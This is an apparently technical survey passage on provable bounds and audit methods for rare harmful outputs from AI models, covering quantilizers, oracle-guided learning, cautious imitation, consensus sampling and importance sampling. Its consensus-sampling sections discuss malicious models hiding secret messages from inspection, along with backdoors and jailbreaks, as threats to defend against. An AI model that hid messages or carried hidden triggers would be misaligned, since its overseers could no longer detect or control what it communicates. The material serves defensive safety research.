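The factors multiply when an agent makes many decisions. Ten separate decisions with s = 0.01 can raise the probability of a particular sequence of ten actions by a factor of 10²⁰. If harm comes from single actions, the total expected harm is at most 100 times the base's. But if harm comes from a combination of actions, such as ten harmless-looking steps that together disable a safety system, the only bound is the factor of 10²⁰, which is too large to be useful. MIRI lists repeated games among the situations in which quantilizers do badly.

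The guarantee also depends on the base distribution. Suppose the trusted human distribution has a harm probability of zero, and the agent uses a learned copy within a total variation distance of 0.01 of it. The copy's harm probability can be 0.01, so with s = 0.01 the quantilizer's harm probability is at most

(0 + 0.01) / 0.01 = 1

This guarantee rules nothing out, and the worst case can happen. If the copy follows the humans 99% of the time and takes one harmful action the other 1%, and that action has the highest expected utility, then it makes up the entire top 1% and the quantilizer always takes it. A KL divergence of 0.01 from the humans to the copy is no better in practice, since it allows a harm probability of 0.995.

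In the mixed form, the bound for a quantilizer with a learned base has a factor of 1/s and a remainder of ε/s, where ε is the total variation distance between the learned base and the trusted one. With s = 0.01, keeping the remainder to one in a million requires a distance of at most 10⁻⁸. If the developer instead knew that the learned base at most doubles the probability of any action, a trusted rate of 10⁻⁹ would give a bound of 2 × 10⁻⁷ with no remainder.

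## Learning and sampling methods designed to keep bad outputs rare

A quantilizer inherits the harm in its base distribution, and a learned base can satisfy a total variation guarantee and still contain a great deal of harm. Some researchers have therefore designed learning and sampling methods with theorems that directly bound the probability of bad outputs. The methods come from different fields, but most compare several models and suppress outputs that only one is likely to produce.

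### Learning with a judge

Learning from good examples alone works badly when no available model matches the target exactly. *Actively Avoiding Nonsense in Generative Models* (Hanneke, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with data spread evenly over an irregular region and a learner that can only output uniform distributions over rectangles. A learner that maximizes likelihood chooses the smallest rectangle containing all the data, and most of that rectangle's area may lie outside the region. A smaller rectangle inside the region would never produce invalid outputs, but the learner rejects it because it gives some real examples probability zero.

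The paper therefore gives the learner an "invalidity oracle", a judge that never makes mistakes and labels any output the learner submits. The target itself produces only valid outputs. The learner has to find a distribution q̂ that satisfies two conditions:

Loss(q̂) ≤ Loss(q*) + ε₁

probability that q̂ produces an invalid output ≤ ε₂

Here q* is the best-fitting model among those in the learner's class that never produce invalid outputs. The loss is capped at M, so a model can leave out a few real examples without an infinite penalty.

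With separate targets for fit and invalid outputs, a developer can accept a rough fit, such as ε₁ = 0.1, and still require that invalid outputs occur at most once in a million. A total variation guarantee doesn't allow this because it has only one ε.

Checking whether a finished model meets the validity target is fairly easy. Hanneke and colleagues note that it takes on the order of 1/ε₂ queries to the judge. By the rule of three, a target of at most one invalid output in a million requires about 3 million valid outputs in a row. This check can be applied to any model, however it was trained. The learning algorithm must find a model that passes it and still fits the data well.

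That search can be infeasible. Suppose each model in the class outputs 0 half the time and its own nonzero number the other half. The only valid outputs are 0 and one hidden number, so the only valid model is the one that uses the hidden number. The target always outputs 0, so its samples contain no information about the hidden number, and each query to the judge rules out only one candidate. If the numbers stand for the 10⁵⁰⁰ texts of 100 tokens, there are too many candidates to search.

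The paper proves a similar result for uniform distributions over boxes in d dimensions, even if the learner is allowed to produce invalid outputs a quarter of the time. Each useful query rules out at most one of about e^(d/216) candidates, or roughly 10²⁰ when d is 10,000.

These lower bounds apply to "proper" learners, which must output a member of the given class. In the example with the hidden number, "always output 0" is valid and fits the data perfectly, but it isn't in the class. For learners without this restriction, Hanneke and colleagues give an algorithm that needs only a polynomial number of queries.

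The algorithm keeps a list of known invalid outputs. In each round it picks the model that fits the data best among those that assign zero probability to every output on the list. It draws a batch of outputs from this model and submits them to the judge. If the whole batch is valid, it returns the model. Otherwise it adds the invalid outputs to the list and starts another round.

If the algorithm still has no valid model after R rounds, it picks one of the R models at random and releases an output from it only if at least one model from a later round could also have produced that output. Otherwise it substitutes a fixed output that it knows to be valid, such as a refusal in the case of a chatbot.

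The filter relies on the invalid outputs the judge has already found. If the chosen model gave probability ε₂/R or more to invalid outputs that another model could also produce, the judge would almost certainly have found one of them in a large enough batch, and the list would then have excluded that other model from all later rounds. So the chosen model shares invalid outputs of total probability below ε₂/R with each later model. There are fewer than R later models, so an invalid output gets through with probability below ε₂. The filter also reduces fit only slightly, because every model that can produce a given real example, except the last, has a later model that can also produce it.

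Up to constant factors, the number of queries is

M² · ln|Q| / (ε₁² · ε₂)

where |Q| is the number of models in the class. For M = 1, ε₁ = 0.1, a trillion models and an invalidity target of one in a million, this is about 2.8 billion queries, roughly 900 times as many as the final check needs. The algorithm also relies on a subroutine that finds the best-fitting model subject to the list, which may itself be hard to compute.

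This theorem doesn't fit language models well, because they give every text a positive probability and so a class of them has no fully valid member to serve as q*. The paper also covers the case where q* may produce invalid outputs with probability up to α, and the learner must keep its own rate below α + ε₂. But distinguishing a rate of α from a rate of α + ε₂ takes on the order of 1/ε₂² queries in general, and the search may take on the order of 1/ε₂ rounds, so the query bound grows as 1/ε₂³. With the same numbers as before, the bound is around 10²⁵ queries. The algorithm also has to go through every model in the class.

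### When validity is cheaper

Rittler and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Distribution Learning with Valid Outputs Beyond the Worst-Case*, look for conditions under which the learner needs fewer queries. If the class contains the target, and the learner picks the model that makes the data most probable, it needs no judge at all. With high probability, on the order of

ln|Q| / min(ε₁², ε₂)

samples are enough to bring the total variation distance below ε₁ and the probability of invalid outputs below ε₂.

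The sample size grows only as 1/ε₂ because invalid outputs waste probability. A model that is invalid more than a fraction ε₂ of the time has less than 1 − ε₂ left for outputs that can appear in the data. Averaged over possible datasets of n samples, the ratio of the data's probability under this model to its probability under the target is therefore at most (1 − ε₂)ⁿ. The chance that the bad model fits the data at least as well as the target can't be larger than this. To rule out all the bad models together with confidence 1 − δ, it is enough that

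n ≥ (ln|Q| + ln(1/δ)) / ε₂

For a trillion models, 95% confidence and a rate of one in a million, this is about 31 million samples, half as many as the Hellinger guarantee required for the same class. If the class consists of all settings of a network with a billion 16-bit parameters, the number rises to about 10¹⁶ samples, each a whole text, which is far more than anyone has. Rittler and Chaudhuri also prove that no proper learner can, in general, need fewer than order 1/ε₂ samples.

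A guarantee on the log loss takes one more step, because a model that gives probability zero to a possible output has infinite log loss. The paper mixes a small amount of the uniform distribution into the learned model, with a weight of one eighth of the smaller of ε₁ and ε₂. This adds some arbitrary outputs, which may be invalid, but few enough to stay within ε₂.

The result depends on a target that never produces anything invalid and that belongs to the class, and internet text meets neither condition.

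The paper's other result assumes that some classifier in a known family separates valid from invalid outputs perfectly, instead of assuming that the class contains the target. The learner trains a model as usual, draws outputs from it, and has the judge label them. It then fits a classifier that agrees with all the labels and accepts the real examples, and releases only outputs that this classifier accepts. If the family has VC dimension D, and every well-fitting model produces valid outputs at least some constant fraction of the time, the judge has to label on the order of D · ln(1/ε₂)/ε₂ outputs. For D = 1,000 and ε₂ = one in a million, that is around 14 billion.

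This is essentially a theory of output filters. It may require many fewer queries than the general algorithm, because the number of queries no longer depends on ε₁ or the size of the model class. But nobody has shown that a practical family of classifiers contains one that identifies harmful outputs perfectly, so in practice certifying a filter still requires testing it.

### An imitator that asks for help

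Hanneke and colleagues assume a fixed target distribution. But an agent's actions affect the situations it faces next, and one mistake can put it in a situation that its training data never covered. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) design an agent that learns to imitate a human demonstrator in a world that never resets.

The agent starts with a finite or countably infinite list of demonstrator models, each with a prior weight, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule whenever the demonstrator acts. At each step it considers only the "top" models. A model is in this set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all heavier models. The agent takes each action with the lowest probability that any top model gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the agent asks the demonstrator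 to act.

Suppose the top set consists of two models of a driver. One gives braking a probability of 0.7 and steering 0.3, and the other gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The agent then brakes with probability 0.7, steers with probability 0.1, and asks for help with probability 0.2.

As long as the true demonstrator is in the top set, the agent is never more likely to choose an action by itself than the demonstrator would be. If the agent asks for help with probability θ, the demonstrator may also choose that action, so its total probability is at most (1 + θ) times the demonstrator's probability of choosing it. The factor is therefore at most 2 per step, which is the kind of bound a quantilizer needs from its learned base.

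Two further theorems show that this isn't trivial. If w is the prior weight of the true demonstrator, the true model stays in the top set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. And the agent asks for help less and less often, because the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most

S = (number of actions) · (24/w + 12) / α³

The main theorem concerns bad events over t steps. Let p be the probability of the event if the demonstrator acts the whole time. Then the probability that the event happens under the agent while the true model stays in the top set is at most

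t²S / [ln(t²S / 27p) − 3 · ln ln(1 + (t²S / 27p)^(1/3))]³

The theorem assumes that neither the environment nor the demonstrator reacts to who chose an action. The bound goes to zero as p goes to zero, so sufficiently unlikely events stay unlikely. Cohen and colleagues argue that this property is what matters for disasters. A rise from one in a billion to 1% is much more worrying than a rise from 1% to 2%, although the two are almost equal under the additive bound.

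But as p falls, the bound shrinks only like a power of the logarithm of p. With two actions, α = 0.01, w = 0.1 and a single step, S is 504 million, and the bound falls below 1 only if p is below about 2 × 10⁻³⁴⁶. For the bound to fall to one in a million, p would need more than 34,000 zeros after the decimal point. The true model may also drop out of the top set at some point, with probability up to α/w (10% here), and the theorem does not cover that case. The theorem is therefore useful only qualitatively, and nobody could use it to certify a rate.

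The agent can be much safer than the theorem suggests. At the first step the true model is in the top set, because its weight of 0.1 is above α. An event with a one-in-a-billion probability under the demonstrator then has at most a two-in-a-billion probability under the agent. Over many steps these factors of two multiply, reaching 2³⁰, or about a billion, after 30 steps in the worst case. If the agent asks for help only 1% of the time, the factor over 100 steps is 2.7. The proof is difficult because the theorem on asking for help limits only the average, and a very unlikely event could occur in exactly those runs where the agent asks far more often than usual.

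Cohen and colleagues also ran a small simulation in which the agent learns to recommend restaurants to three fussy clients of a travel agency. The list contained about half a million demonstrator models, and α was 10⁻¹⁴. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the agent asked for help about 487 times on average, and no client quit. For one recommendation, the top models' probabilities ranged from 0.11 to 0.44, and the agent used the lowest, 0.11.

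The true demonstrator was on the list in this simulation, as the theorems require. This is a strong assumption for a real person, and the authors call it infeasible in many settings. Someone also has to choose α well below w without knowing w. A smaller α makes the agent more cautious, and the bound on its requests for help grows as 1/α³. Watching the demonstrator for a while first can help, since it may considerably raise the true model's weight.

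### Copyright protection and the minimum of two models

A minimum over models can also limit bad outputs without Bayesian weights. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, want a model to reproduce a protected work hardly more often than a model that has never seen that work. They divide the training data into two parts so that each protected work appears in only one of them, and train one model on each part. For any given work, at least one of the two models, q₁ and q₂, has never seen it. The combined model is

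p(y) = min(q₁(y), q₂(y)) / Z

Dividing by Z, the sum of the minimums over all outputs, makes the probabilities add up to 1. This sum equals 1 − TV(q₁, q₂). The minimum is never larger than either probability, so for any event A,

p(A) ≤ q(A) / (1 − TV(q₁, q₂))

where q can be either model, and in particular the one that hasn't seen the work. This amounts to a limit on maximum divergence.

Total variation distance weakens this bound far less than the additive one, because it only affects the factor. Suppose each model reproduces a different protected text from its own training data half the time, and otherwise the two behave identically. Their distance is 0.5, so an additive bound would still allow copying half the time. Taking the minimum of the two models' probabilities removes both texts, since each has probability zero under one of the models, and the factor in the guarantee is only 2.

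Vyas and colleagues also give a version that samples from a model trained on all the data. It releases an output only if the full model's probability for it is at most 2ᵇ times its probability under each of q₁ and q₂, where b is a chosen number of bits. They tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, after adding many copies of two extra images. The copies made up about 2% of the training set. With b = 500, the filter rejected 3.5% of the outputs, and none of 2,000 released images was a copy.

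The guaranteed factor in this test is about 2⁵⁰¹. That may be good enough for copyright, because by the paper's estimate a model that has never seen a particular image would reproduce it exactly with probability around 2⁻⁷⁶⁸⁰. The same factor would be useless for harm in general, because outputs can be harmful in many ways and a good model might still produce a harmful one once in a billion answers. Multiplying that rate by 2⁵⁰¹ gives a probability bound far above 1.

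### Consensus sampling

In copyright protection, the two models are honest but have memorized different things. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) extends the approach to groups in which some models may be malicious. Its main example is steganography, the hiding of secret messages in ordinary-looking text or images. With some schemes, no efficient inspection of the output can detect the message, so no practical judge can recognize the harmful outputs and count them.

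The algorithm takes k models, the number s of them assumed to be safe, and a maximum number of rounds R. It doesn't require anyone to identify the safe models. Each model has to serve as both generator and evaluator.

1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw an output y from it.
2. Compute the probability that each of the k models gives to y.
3. Release y with probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these probabilities, divided by the average of all k.
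4. If y is not released, try again, and abstain after R failed rounds.

Suppose two of three models are safe. The unsafe model gives some image a probability of 0.01 because the image encodes a secret, and the safe models each give it 10⁻⁹. The average of the two smallest probabilities is 10⁻⁹ and the average of all three is about 0.0033. If the algorithm draws this image, it releases it with a probability equal to the ratio of these averages, about 3 × 10⁻⁷. If it draws an output to which all three models give the same probability, it always releases it.

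The proof of safety is short. In any one round, the probability of drawing y is the average of all k probabilities. Multiplying this by the release probability leaves the average of the s smallest. Over R rounds, the probability of releasing y is therefore at most R times that average. Now add this up over all harmful outputs. For each y, the s smallest probabilities have a sum no larger than the probabilities under any fixed group of s models, including the s models with the lowest harm probabilities. Therefore

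P(harmful output) ≤ R × (average harm probability of the s safest models)

If two of three models have a harm probability of 10⁻⁹ and R is 10, the algorithm's harm probability is at most 10⁻⁸, even if the third model always produces harm. The bound holds for every prompt and every definition of harm. Kalai and colleagues also prove that no other way of combining the same models can abstain less often without weakening this guarantee.

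The algorithm also limits how much a malicious model can communicate. Its output is distributed as if the safe models had produced R candidates and the malicious models could influence only which candidate is released, or whether the algorithm abstains. A choice among R + 1 options carries at most log₂(R + 1) bits, or about 2.3 bits when R is 4. Over many answers, the leaked bits can add up to a longer message.

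### How often consensus sampling abstains

An algorithm that always abstains is perfectly safe, so the guarantee means little without a limit on abstention. The exact probability of abstaining is (1 − Z)ᴿ, where Z is the average of the s smallest probabilities, summed over all outputs. When more than half of the models are safe,

Z ≥ Δ / s

where Δ is the overlap of the safe models. To compute it, take the lowest probability that any safe model gives to each output, and add these up. For two models the overlap is 1 minus their total variation distance.

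If two of three models are safe and their overlap is 0.2, the probability of abstaining after R rounds is at most 0.9ᴿ. Reducing this bound to 1% takes 44 rounds, which also raises the upper bound on the probability of harm to 44 times that of the safe models. If the safe models' harm probability is 10⁻⁹, the upper bound is still only 4.4 × 10⁻⁸.

Kalai and colleagues tested the algorithm on 30 prompts with Janus-Pro-7B, an open image generator. Two of the three sources sampled ordinary images from the model. The third hid a fictitious 20-digit credit card number in its images, and a decoder recovered the number from all 150 of them. Choosing a source at random would release an image with a hidden number a third of the time.

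| Rounds R | Abstentions | Abstentions expected from theory | Images with a hidden number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 50% | 0 of 30 |
| 2 | 23% | 25% | 0 of 30 |
| 3 | 10% | 12.5% | 0 of 30 |
| 4 | 0% | 6% | 0 of 30 |

The experiment produced no unsafe image in 30 attempts, but the 95% interval for the true rate still reaches 12%, so this is very weak evidence about rare failures. The theorem gives a much stronger bound. The probability that an ordinary image decodes to a particular number of this length by accident should be about 2⁻⁶⁷, so with four rounds the algorithm would release such an image with a probability of at most about 3 × 10⁻²⁰.

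The experiment was also an easy case, and Kalai and colleagues describe it as a sanity check. The malicious source gave its own image a probability of 1, which made it very easy to spot, and the two ordinary sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely. Even then, the expected abstention rate is one half per round, because the malicious source gives ordinary images a probability of zero, which halves the average of the two smallest probabilities.

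### Low overlap and the need for safe models

Separately trained language models overlap much less, especially on long answers. Vyas and colleagues trained two 350-million-parameter models on separate parts of a web dataset and combined them by taking the minimum of their probabilities at every token. The bound on the maximum divergence averaged 0.228 bits per token. Over 100 tokens, this adds up to about 23 bits, or a factor of about seven million, so a harm probability of one in a billion could rise to 0.7%. For two 125-million-parameter models, the average was 0.508 bits per token, so overlap may increase with model size.

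If whole answers overlapped by only one part in seven million, consensus sampling with three models could need about 65 million rounds to bring abstention down to 1%, and the factor on harm would also be 65 million. The real overlap may be higher than this token-by-token estimate. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model tends to keep the punctuation style already in the text, so a difference in style need not reduce the overlap again at every later token. Overlap may already be high enough for yes-or-no decisions and other short, tightly specified answers.

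Kalai and colleagues also suggest ways to make the models' outputs overlap more. For example, several large models could write short hints for a small model that is too weak to hide messages, and the small model would write the answer. The outputs would then overlap more because they all come from the same small model. The researchers haven't tested these ideas, and in this example a hint might carry something harmful.

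The method also needs models that are already safe. It may work well against backdoors, which are hidden triggers for bad behaviour, because an attacker would have to plant the same trigger in more than k − s of the models. It offers little protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training, because some of them work on many models at once. Models trained on similar data may well share many of their failures, just as the 27 programs failed together more often than independence would predict.

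When a reliable judge exists, consensus sampling doesn't make it easier to certify a harm probability. Guaranteeing one in a million with ten rounds requires the safe models' average harm probability to be at most one in ten million, and by the rule of three, showing this takes about 30 million clean samples per model. Testing the combined system directly takes only 3 million. The theorem is more useful for harms that no judge can detect, where direct testing is impossible. But then there must be another reason to believe that enough of the models are safe, such as independent development by organizations that are unlikely to plant the same secret.

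### A variant that never abstains

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a version called Reliable Consensus Sampling, which always returns an answer. If all R rounds fail, it takes the rejected candidates with the highest release probabilities, keeping at most s of them. From these it returns the one with the largest total probability under the k − s models that favour it most. The bound on harm becomes

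R × (average harm probability of the safe models) + (1 − Z)ᴿ × ρ

where ρ is the probability that this last step returns a harmful output.

The added term shrinks slowly with R when Z is small, and ρ can be close to 1. The paper treats the term as negligible because it shrinks exponentially as R grows. With Z = 0.1 and 44 rounds, the term can be as large as 1%, far above the 4.4 × 10⁻⁸ in the example with abstention. Reducing it to one in a million takes 131 rounds. With Z at one in ten million, the term is still almost ρ after a thousand rounds. The variant therefore reintroduces the kind of additive error that makes total variation bounds weak for rare harm.

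The rule for choosing among rejected candidates can also favour a malicious model. In the image experiment's set-up with R = 2, both rounds fail a quarter of the time, and in eight out of nine of these cases at least one candidate contains a hidden number. The variant keeps both candidates and returns the one with the highest probability under any single model. In these cases it would return an image with a hidden number, because the model that generated it gives it a probability of 1. The variant would therefore release a hidden number about 22% of the time, while ordinary consensus sampling would almost never do so.

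In the paper's simulations, the variant has an average "safe rate" of 77%, compared with 13% for consensus sampling. The safe rate is the share of runs that return an answer from a safe model, so abstentions lower it. Nobody judged whether the answers themselves were harmful. Consensus sampling abstained in 76% of runs and returned an answer from an unsafe model in about 12%. The variant never abstains, and it returned an answer from an unsafe model in 23% of runs, almost twice as often as consensus sampling.

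## Estimating rare harmful outputs by reweighting samples

Certifying a rate of one in a million by counting harmful answers takes about 3 million samples, and no method that uses only samples can do much better. But an auditor who can also look up the probability the model assigns to any text can sometimes need far fewer.

Model B differs from the harmless model A only in giving one harmful text h a probability of one in a million. Suppose the auditor also has a third model that outputs h 10% of the time. In 29 samples from this third model, h has a 95% chance of appearing at least once. The auditor can then look up h's probability under the model being audited, which is zero for A and one in a million for B. This works only because the third model produces h often enough for the auditor to find it.

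### How importance sampling works

Importance sampling uses the same idea to estimate a total harm probability. Let P be the model under test, Q the proposal model that the auditor samples from, and H the harmful set for one query. Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(x) turns the harm probability into an average under Q:

P(H) = Σ over x in H of P(x) = Σ over x in H of Q(x) · [P(x) / Q(x)]

The auditor therefore draws n outputs from Q and has the judge label them. Each harmful output gets a weight, the ratio of its probability under P to its probability under Q. The estimate is the sum of these weights divided by n:

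estimate = (1/n) · Σ over harmful samples of P(xᵢ) / Q(xᵢ)

The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over repeated runs is exactly P(H). This holds for any n, as long as Q gives a positive probability to every harmful output that P can produce.

Suppose harmful outputs have a total probability of one in a million under P and 10% under Q, and each is 100,000 times more likely under Q than under P. Every harmful sample then has a weight of 0.00001. A run of 1,000 samples from Q contains about 100 harmful ones, so the estimate is about 100 × 0.00001 / 1,000, or one in a million. The number of harmful samples typically varies by about 9.5 between runs, so the estimate is typically off by about 9.5%. Sampling directly from P would take about 111 million samples to reach the same accuracy.

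Real weights are rarely equal. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance of the estimate into two parts:

variance / P(H)² = (1/n) · [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r]

Here r is the proposal's harm probability, Q(H), and χ² is the chi-squared divergence between P and Q restricted to harmful outputs. The first part is large if the proposal rarely produces harm, and the second is large if the relative frequencies of its harmful outputs differ greatly from those of the model under test. In the example, r is 0.1 and χ² is zero, so the relative variance is 9/n.

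The ideal proposal outputs only harmful texts, each with probability P(x)/P(H), which makes both parts zero. Every sample then has a weight of exactly P(H), so one sample is enough. But constructing this proposal requires knowing P(H), the number the auditor wants, so in practice researchers look for approximations.

Good approximations are hard to find for long outputs because a text's weight is a product of one ratio per token. If P gives each token 1.1 times its probability under Q, a 100-token text has a weight of about 13,800.

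### Harmful answers from five open models

Angell and colleagues first measured how much harm ordinary testing misses. Without using jailbreaks, they gave five open models 313 queries from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of requests that a model should refuse. Most models looked safe under greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token and so produces one fixed answer per query. The researchers then sampled 10,000 answers to each query at temperature 1.0.

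| Model | Queries with a harmful greedy answer | Queries with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With few samples per query, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer queries than Qwen2.5-7B did. After 1,000 samples per query, Llama-3.1-8B had given harmful answers to more queries, so a test with one answer per query can rank two models in the wrong order.

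Rare mistakes by the judge could inflate the last column. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of queries would seem to have a harmful answer even if none did. The result for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge makes mistakes less often than that. If its mistakes were spread evenly over the queries, it wrongly flagged at most about one in 50,000 of that model's answers. The error rate may be higher for models that write differently.

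These tests took more than 3 million answers per model. Angell and colleagues reduce this number through importance sampling, using as the proposal a version of the same model that refuses harmful requests less often. If the proposal differs too much from the original model, it produces many harmful answers, but in words the original would hardly ever use, so the importance weights vary greatly. Two adjustments keep the proposal closer to the original. One averages the two models' next-token probabilities, and the other switches to the original after a set number of tokens. The researchers use a tenth of the queries to estimate which settings bring the proposal closest to the ideal one in KL divergence, then apply those settings to every query.

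The resulting estimates match those from direct sampling but need 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples are enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. The method also worked for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and made-up facts, each tested on 20 innocuous queries. It was always at least as accurate as direct sampling with the same number of samples, and its advantage was larger for the rarer behaviour.

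The comparison can't validate the smallest estimates, because 10,000 direct samples give little information about rates below one in 10,000, and Angell and colleagues leave out queries for which direct sampling found no harm. For one query about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the method put Phi-4's harm probability at 5 × 10⁻¹². Checking that directly would take hundreds of billions of samples. For the same query, its estimate for Qwen2.5-7B was exactly zero because the judge flagged none of the proposal's answers. The true value can't be zero for a model that gives every text a positive probability.

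When another language model reworded that query, the estimate for Qwen2.5-7B rose from zero to 14%. Angell and colleagues collected 25 rewordings for each of 309 queries. None were written to get around the model's safety training, but many changed the harm probability by several orders of magnitude. The worst rewording of a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes raised the estimate for Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19%.

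Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates such differences, but direct sampling confirmed that they are real. On a subset of 100 queries with 100 answers each, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original queries and to 61% of the worst rewordings. For Phi-4, the shares were 5% and 31%. An accurate harm probability for one wording is therefore poor evidence of the harm probability for another wording of the same query.

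To extend their estimates to new queries, Angell and colleagues consider the chance that at least one of n future queries has a harm probability above some threshold τ. If F(τ) is the share of queries with a harm probability of at most τ, and the queries are independent, this chance is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ

For example, if 1% of queries exceed the threshold, there is a 63% chance that at least one of the next 100 will. The researchers estimated F from 30% of their 7,725 rewordings, and its predictions for the other 70% were accurate. But they split the rewordings at random, so almost every question in the 70% also appeared in the 30% in slightly different words. The test shows that the formula works for new phrasings of familiar questions, but it provides much less evidence about new questions. For those, researchers have developed methods that vary the input.

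### Extrapolating from a less safe variant

In 2026, Pernice and Aranguri also used a less safe variant of a model, blending its next-token scores with the original's. A setting α controls the proportions, from 0 for the variant alone to 1 for the original alone. They measured how often the blend complied with a harmful request at α intervals of 0.05, and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the compliance rate wherever the rate was below 50%. They then extended the line to α = 1 to estimate the original model's compliance rate.

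If the blend complied 10% of the time at α = 0.6, 1% at 0.7 and 0.1% at 0.8, the line would predict a rate of one in 100,000 for the original. A few thousand samples would be enough to measure the three higher rates.

Pernice and Aranguri tested this on Qwen 3 4B with 200 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. They took the requests the model never complied with in 100 samples and divided them into two groups by whether it complied at least once in 100,000. Their method needed up to 30 times fewer samples than direct sampling to separate the groups equally well, and it separated them better than importance sampling did. The importance sampling drew directly from the less safe variant, without the adjustments Angell and colleagues use to bring a proposal closer to the original model, so a better-tuned version might have done better.

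The measure of success is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen request from the first group gets a higher estimate than one from the second. AUROC depends only on the order of the estimates, so it wouldn't change if every estimate were a thousand times too low. A developer could use the method to decide which requests need more testing, but the 30-fold saving doesn't show that any particular estimated rate is accurate.

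The straight line is an empirical regularity, and Pernice and Aranguri warn that it may not hold in other settings. For any single harmful text, the mathematics of blending makes the curve either straight or bent downwards. If it bends downwards, a line fitted at lower values of α overestimates the value at α = 1, which errs on the side of caution. The curve for the total over many harmful texts can also bend upwards, because different texts may make up most of the total at different values of α. The line then underestimates the value at α = 1.

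### Harm that the proposal rarely produces

An estimate from importance sampling can be precise, reproducible and far too low. Suppose there are two kinds of harm:

| | Probability under the model | Probability under the proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| First kind | 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 | 10⁻⁵ |
| Second kind | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁷ | 1,000 |

The first kind might be compliance with dangerous requests, the behavior the auditor chose the proposal to produce. The second might be a confident but wrong drug dose, which there is no reason to expect a less safe variant to give more often.

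A thousand samples from the proposal contain about 100 examples of the first kind and have a one-in-10,000 chance of containing any of the second kind. Nearly every run therefore gives an estimate of about 10⁻⁶, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.8 to 1.2 × 10⁻⁶. The true harm probability is about 10⁻⁴, a hundred times higher.

The estimator is still unbiased. In the one run in 10,000 that includes the second kind, that single sample has a weight of 1,000 and raises the estimate to about 100%. Averaged over all runs, this exactly offsets the harm that the other runs miss. But an auditor usually has only one run. In this example the variance is about a thousand times that of direct sampling, though almost no run would reveal it.

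Extrapolation between models can miss the same harm. If the proposal is the less safe variant, and each kind of harm follows its own straight line as α increases, the second kind overtakes the first only at α = 0.75. At that point both have rates of about one in 56,000, too low to show up in 100 samples per setting, so the fitted line follows the first kind down to 10⁻⁶.

Diagnostics based on the observed weights don't help, because those weights "cannot certify coverage of unobserved event paths", as Yang and colleagues put it. A common diagnostic is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which falls when a few large weights dominate. In the example, the 100 harmful samples all have the same weight, so their effective sample size is 100, the best possible value, even though the chi-squared divergence among harmful outputs is about 980,000.

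It is hard to measure how often this happens with real models, because the true harm probability is usually unknown. Yang and colleagues therefore chose events whose probabilities they could compute, such as a particular token appearing somewhere in a text of up to 50 tokens. In each ordinary sample, they added up the token's probability of coming next at every position until it first appeared. The average of this sum is exactly the probability of the event, so samples that never contain the token can give an accurate reference value even for a one-in-a-billion event. This method works for a blacklist of tokens, but not for harm that a judge can recognize only in a finished text.

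The method trains a copy of the model to produce the event more often while penalizing departures from the original. On GPT-2 Small, for 60 events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, 95% of estimates were typically within a factor of about 15 of the truth. Each estimate used 128 samples after training, and training took another 38,400 samples per event. For events between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, the method needed less than one eight-hundredth as much computing as direct sampling would have, including training.

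The saving in computation shrank when an event could happen in more ways. The largest saving was 35-fold when three given tokens had to appear in a fixed order. When they could appear in any order, it was 11-fold, and for the more common events training used more computation than it saved. There are far more ways to give harmful advice than to order three tokens, and no formula specifies which tokens the advice will use. The results show that a well-targeted proposal can estimate very low rates, but this one was trained with a signal tied directly to the event.

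Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, observed a mild case of missed harm. They tuned proposals to estimate how often a small story-writing model produces text above a strict toxicity threshold, and the estimates were within 8% of the reference. When they lowered the threshold and reweighted the same samples, the true rate rose from 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴, but the estimates rose only to about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, about 60% too low. The proposals were tuned toward the most toxic stories and seldom produced the milder ones that now also counted. An auditor who widens the definition of harm after testing may therefore need a new proposal and new samples.

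Importance sampling can show that a model fails a safety requirement, but it can't by itself show that the model passes. The estimate is unbiased and never negative, so it can exceed 20 times the true value in at most 5% of runs. If a run gives an estimate of one in 1,000, the auditor can be 95% confident that the harm probability is at least one in 20,000, however poor the proposal is. There is no comparable upper limit without further assumptions.

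### What it costs to repair the proposal

Mixing in some of the original model's own outputs prevents the extreme weights. For each sample, the auditor draws a whole output from the original with probability a, and from the proposal otherwise. The mixture gives every text at least a times its original probability:

Mix(x) = a · P(x) + (1 − a) · Q(x) ≥ a · P(x)

No weight can then exceed 1/a, and the variance is at most about 1/a times that of direct sampling. With a = 0.5, the second kind of harm has a weight of about 2 instead of 1,000.

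The auditor is still unlikely to see this harm. Half the samples now come from the original, where the harm has a probability of 10⁻⁴, so it appears in about 5% of runs of 1,000 samples. In the other 95% of runs, the estimate is still about 10⁻⁶.

For a certificate, the auditor has to allow for harm that hasn't appeared. The rule of three limits its probability under the mixture to 3/n. Its probability under the original can be 1/a times larger, so the certified bound is

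3 / (a · n)

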